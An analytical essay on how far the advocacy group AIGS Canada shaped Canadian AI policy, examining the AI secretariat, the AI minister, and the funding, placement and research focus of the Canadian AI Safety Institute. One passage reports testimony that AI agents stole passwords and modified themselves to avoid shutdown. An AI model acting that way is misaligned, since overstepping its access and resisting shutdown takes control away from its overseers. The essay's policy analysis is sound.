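The government's actions more closely matched AIGS Canada's demand for a central agency. According to The Logic, the government set up a central AI secretariat in July 2024, nine months after the first white paper and weeks after AIGS Canada's deadline. By then, AIGS Canada was calling for a ministry instead. The secretariat soon moved from the centre of government to ISED, which AIGS Canada had considered the wrong place for it, to support Solomon after he joined the cabinet.

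Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, 11 months after AIGS Canada asked for a ministry and just inside its deadline. His appointment met the group's main aim, a direct voice for AI in cabinet. But he works through ISED, which also has an industry minister, and has no separate department to house AI regulators, as AIGS Canada had proposed. His priorities also differ from the group's. BetaKit reports that he has pushed Canadian companies hard to adopt AI and wants "light, tight, [and] right" regulation.

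In both cases the demand came before the decision, which is necessary for influence but far from enough to prove it. AIGS Canada could reach the people in charge through its meetings and testimony, and Tessari L'Allié had called in committee for a central agency six months before the secretariat appeared. But coordinating AI policy from one place is a fairly obvious idea when many departments deal with AI. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, later recommended a coordinating unit too, though her company's interests are quite different from AIGS Canada's. Carney also had his own reason to appoint an AI minister, since he wanted the government itself to use more AI.

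AIGS Canada also asked for more than $500 million in research money, a licensing commission and passage of the AI and Data Act, and got none of them. These failures matter because a group that makes many requests over several years will see some of them met even if nobody in government reads its papers. An internal memo or a former official's account crediting AIGS Canada would be much stronger evidence of its influence than the order of events. Without one, the group plausibly helped bring about the secretariat, but it is less likely to have had much to do with the minister's appointment.

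The case that AIGS Canada influenced CAISI is weaker still, because the group did not ask for an institute by name until after Trudeau had promised one. In its briefing notes, the government instead points to the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. AIGS Canada's warnings may have made some politicians more receptive to the idea, but they could have heard similar warnings from Bengio.

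## How CAISI measures up to AIGS Canada's demands

AIGS Canada has said little about CAISI. Its most specific criticism predates the institute's launch by more than four months. Its white paper of 26 June 2024 called the planned $50 million insufficient for the scale of the problem. The group seems not to have commented on the launch itself. Its news page has no items between one on the compute fund in September 2024 and one on automated decisions in government in January 2025.

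The group first commented on CAISI as a working institute in its October 2025 white paper. In it, Tessari L'Allié listed the combined $100 million for CAISI and displaced workers among Canada's most forward-looking steps on AI, along with signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from the 2023 summit. But he also wrote that the government "has not yet responded to AGI development". He thought it had put research and competitiveness first and had aimed its rules at earlier kinds of AI. He saw some signs of change, including Canadian money for Britain's Alignment Project. That money came through CAISI, although he credited the government as a whole.

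On 9 March 2026 he told the House of Commons industry committee that steps such as creating CAISI were "not enough" and that most of the work lay ahead. He gave no reasons specific to the institute. In his 2026 history of the group, he complained that Canada's main decision makers had shown no awareness of superintelligence in what they said or did.

AIGS Canada does not appear to have published a detailed assessment of CAISI. But the group's older arguments about safety funding and ISED apply to the institute, and they can now be checked against its two years of work.

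### Money

CAISI's original budget totals $50 million, an average of $10 million a year. That total is a tenth of the $500 million minimum that AIGS Canada wanted. The gap in research funding is slightly larger, because AIGS Canada wanted the $500 million for research alone, while CAISI's budget also has to pay for its policy office.

CAISI's original budget of $10 million a year is small for this field. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, a round figure for illustration, it would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. The British institute's £66 million a year is roughly $120 million at $1.80 to the pound, or about 12 times CAISI's original budget. Britain has about 1.7 times Canada's population.

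The second $50 million, from June 2026, would bring CAISI's annual funding to about a sixth of the British figure if it is new money spread over five years. If the government spent it all in two years, CAISI would have about $35 million a year for that time, still less than a third of the British figure. The two sums total a fifth of what AIGS Canada asked for in 2024.

CAISI also did worse than commercial projects in the same strategy. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports $130 million for commercialising AI research, including support for researchers who want to found start-ups. The November 2026 budget may have improved CAISI's position, since it included funding for AI governance. But its main AI measure was financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign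 AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026).

| Sum | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2024 budget | $50 million | Five years | $10 million |
| CAISI with the 2026 money, if it is new and lasts five years | $100 million | Two overlapping periods | About $20 million during the overlap |
| AIGS Canada's request for safety and governance research | More than $500 million | Not specified | More than $100 million if spread over five years |
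| 20% of the AI Compute Access Fund at its 2024 size | $60 million | Three years | $20 million |
| British institute | Not applicable | Yearly budget | About $120 million (£66 million) |

The best defence of the smaller budget is that institutes in the international network share tests and methods, so CAISI can use British work on frontier models instead of duplicating it, and spend its own money on subjects that others neglect. CIFAR's grants also seem to have started slowly, and a budget ten times larger might have gone partly to weak projects. AIGS Canada published only a total for its research request, so it is hard to judge whether Canadian researchers could have used the money well.

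The federal government also funds some AI safety research outside CAISI's budget, though nobody seems to have published a total for Canada's spending on AI safety. David Duvenaud, the computer scientist who testified beside Tessari L'Allié in March 2026, told the committee that he had federal money through the Vector Institute, a CIFAR research chair and the Schwartz Reisman Institute. He praised these programmes for keeping talent in Canada and letting researchers take a long view.

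These replies count more against the $500 million figure than against a bigger institute. CAISI needs its own staff who can understand a foreign test result, reproduce it and explain it to a minister. Slow spending may also be due as much to small, short grants as to a shortage of researchers. CIFAR gave each of its four alignment projects $165,000 for one year, which is little to rely on when hiring a team or moving into a new field.

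AIGS Canada's request for at least 20% of the AI Compute Access Fund would have come to at least $60 million, since the fund turned out to be worth $300 million over three years, according to the law firm Torys (2024). A reader in June 2024 could have taken 20% to mean as much as $400 million, because the 2024 budget gave a single figure of $2 billion for the fund and a wider computing strategy, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists it. Even the smaller amount, $20 million a year, is twice CAISI's original annual budget.

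However, the fund was a poor match for the request. Torys describes it as help for businesses and innovators, especially in fields such as energy, life sciences and advanced manufacturing. Other parts of the computing strategy suit safety researchers better, including $60 million for AI institutes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* also included plans for a secure research computing facility, with the NRC as one of its two leaders. CAISI's government-directed projects might be able to use it.

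There is no sign that the government reserved any of the fund for safety. It had another chance to do so in June 2026, when it added $700 million to a programme that subsidises companies' computing costs, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). If that programme is the Access Fund, the fund now totals $1 billion, and a 20% share would be $200 million, twice the total the government has promised CAISI.

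### A safety institute in a department that promotes AI

In 2024, AIGS Canada objected to ISED's role on the grounds that one department should not both promote and regulate AI. The group does not seem to have asked for CAISI to be moved out of ISED, and its objection does not apply directly to CAISI, which is a research institute and not a regulator.

If CAISI tested a Canadian company's model and found its safeguards easy to break, publishing the result would help the company's customers but embarrass a business that ISED wants to succeed. Even without suppressing the finding, officials could respond to that conflict by delaying publication, softening the wording or choosing a less awkward subject for the next test. There is no public evidence that ISED has done any of this, but CAISI already has an agreement to work with one such company, Cohere.

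In its 2026 strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and treats low trust and poor AI literacy as the main obstacles to adoption. In a September 2025 briefing note, the department wrote that CAISI's work would build public trust, "which is essential for successful AI adoption and innovation".

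Building trust in AI is an awkward job for a body that studies its dangers. If CAISI found that a popular model was unsafe, trust in AI ought to fall, and the institute's good science would make the department's target harder to reach. The government can answer that only honest testing earns lasting trust. In the long run that is probably right, because a hidden flaw that later caused an accident would hurt adoption more than an early warning. But a minister with a target to meet and an election to fight may not be thinking that far ahead.

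The obvious reply to AIGS Canada is that CAISI studies AI and does not regulate it, so it has no licences to grant and companies cannot lobby ISED for an easy approval. University researchers do much of the work through CIFAR, at some distance from the minister. ISED's contacts with companies are also useful, because CAISI depends on companies' consent to test models. AIGS Canada had accepted a similar argument when it proposed placing its licensing commission in ISED.

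That reply covers approvals but leaves out credibility. CAISI's lack of legal power makes its independence more important, because it can only publish or advise, and its findings matter only if people believe them. A regulator can act on a finding even if a company disputes it.

The government argues that CAISI's design saves time and money. CIFAR already had ties to the three national AI institutes, and the NRC already had laboratories, so CAISI could start work without building either. But existing institutions have their own conflicts. Duvenaud told the committee that the Vector Institute is in an awkward position because it wants to work closely with industry and adopt AI as fast as possible, while Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer associated with it, warns of "all these horrible risks". Moving CAISI's office out of ISED would not remove that tension at the institutions where its researchers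 work.

An outside proposal from the spring of 2024 dealt with the problem by dividing the work between two bodies. *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI* (Cass-Beggs, 2024) put scientific independence first among eight principles for the new institute. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, also wanted the institute to have close contact with officials, including those in national security. Because this conflicts somewhat with independence, he proposed a separate central body in government to turn the institute's research into policy. That body would weigh public safety, security, privacy, competition and foreign affairs alongside innovation.

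This resembles the central agency that AIGS Canada had proposed six months earlier, with an independent research institute added. Canada has versions of both parts, but CAISI's office and the AI secretariat are both in ISED, so one department oversees the safety research and much of the policy that might follow from it. That seems a stronger objection than CAISI's placement in ISED alone, because Cass-Beggs wanted a second body that could assess findings with other interests in mind.

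### Loss of control and nearer risks

On paper, CAISI's mandate covers AIGS Canada's main worry, that an AI could escape its operators' control, because such an AI would hinder human oversight. But the mandate is broad. In a November 2024 briefing note, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada listed the institute's key areas of research, which included the governance of synthetic content and methods for assessing model risks.

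Synthetic content has been a more visible part of CAISI's work than loss of control. CAISI pledged $1 million to the Alignment Project, about 2% of its original budget. That share probably understates CAISI's work on loss of control, since it excludes the NRC's work on autonomous agents, but $1 million is a small sum for the risk that AIGS Canada considers most serious.

Some of the work may also be secret. In December 2024, a month after the launch, da Mota and Cass-Beggs wrote in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* that they expected the NRC's share to include classified projects. Research on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, for example, could well be classified. The public list of projects may therefore make CAISI look more concerned with deepfakes than it is.

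Da Mota and Cass-Beggs, both at CIGI, called the institute "an essential building block" and said its design included many features experts had recommended. They were less sure it would work on the right problems. They wanted CAISI to concentrate on the most severe global risks, including loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI, because countries can address these only by working together. They thought this focus would also earn Canada a central place in international talks.

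A fair argument for doing the opposite is that a small institute might do more good by working on neglected problems than by adding a little to a large foreign effort. Britain already studies loss of control with far more money, while foreign institutes have little reason to study AI-generated evidence in Canadian courts. People are also suffering from fraud and biased systems now.

The strength of this argument depends on how much useful work on loss of control remains undone and how soon it will be needed. In October 2025, Tessari L'Allié warned that governments might have less than 18 months, which would give them until about April 2027 at most. On that schedule, one-year grants awarded in 2026 would barely produce results in time. Someone who expects AGI in 15 years could reasonably see the same grants as a good start, with time to expand them later.

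The difference between near and distant risks has also become less clear. Tessari L'Allié told the industry committee in March 2026 that agents had already stolen passwords and modified themselves to avoid shutdown while pursuing ordinary goals. If he is right that these incidents are early forms of losing control, the NRC's project on agents deals with a present danger as well as a future one. But he was asking for more than research, because he said governments had little or no view of what agents were doing. A study of agents' risks does not provide continuous monitoring.

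CIGI researchers Da Mota and Cass-Beggs also identified a gap in governance research. They wanted CAISI to spend part of its money on lawyers and social scientists who would study who should decide whether a company may develop a dangerous system, how to weigh its benefits against public safety, and how governments should respond together to an AI emergency. AIGS Canada had included policy research in its $500 million request for similar reasons. The projects the government has highlighted are mostly technical. The collaboration on evidence in court involves legal questions, but they are far removed from the question of who may build a dangerous AI.

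This helps explain how AIGS Canada could praise CAISI and still say that Canada had no response to AGI. Tessari L'Allié wanted a response that ranged from treaties to tax reform, and a research institute can do only a little of that. Even if CAISI carried out its present mandate superbly, his verdict would stay the same, because it is a judgment on the cabinet more than on the institute.

### Why research cannot replace a law

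Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reached a similar conclusion from a very different perspective. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, he criticised the government's AI strategy, released on 4 June 2026, for spending freely while putting off hard choices about law. He wrote that more money for CAISI could not on its own deal with risks such as automated hiring decisions and police use of AI.

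Hiring is a good test of his argument. CAISI could fund a study showing that a common hiring program rejects qualified people from a particular group. Canadian human rights law already forbids employers to discriminate, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected her has little reason to complain, and the study would not oblige the employer to tell her. Geist wants an AI transparency act that would require disclosure of where organisations use AI, which works companies train their models on, and when governments or police demand information about users. The strategy instead includes a promise to work on transparency and a voluntary certification programme.

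Geist does not support AIGS Canada's original plan for a licensing commission. He thinks the government was justified in dropping a broad law like the European Union's, which has proved hard to put into practice, and most of his concerns are about AI that people already use. AIGS Canada, by contrast, wanted the AI and Data Act passed and strengthened. Both still think research is not enough, and their agreement makes the point more persuasive because it does not depend on believing that AGI is near.

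The government has promised new privacy and online safety laws, which Geist considers necessary but too narrow. Solomon has said the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation, and there is some merit in learning how to measure a danger before writing rules about it. The tests CAISI helps develop could later become legal requirements.
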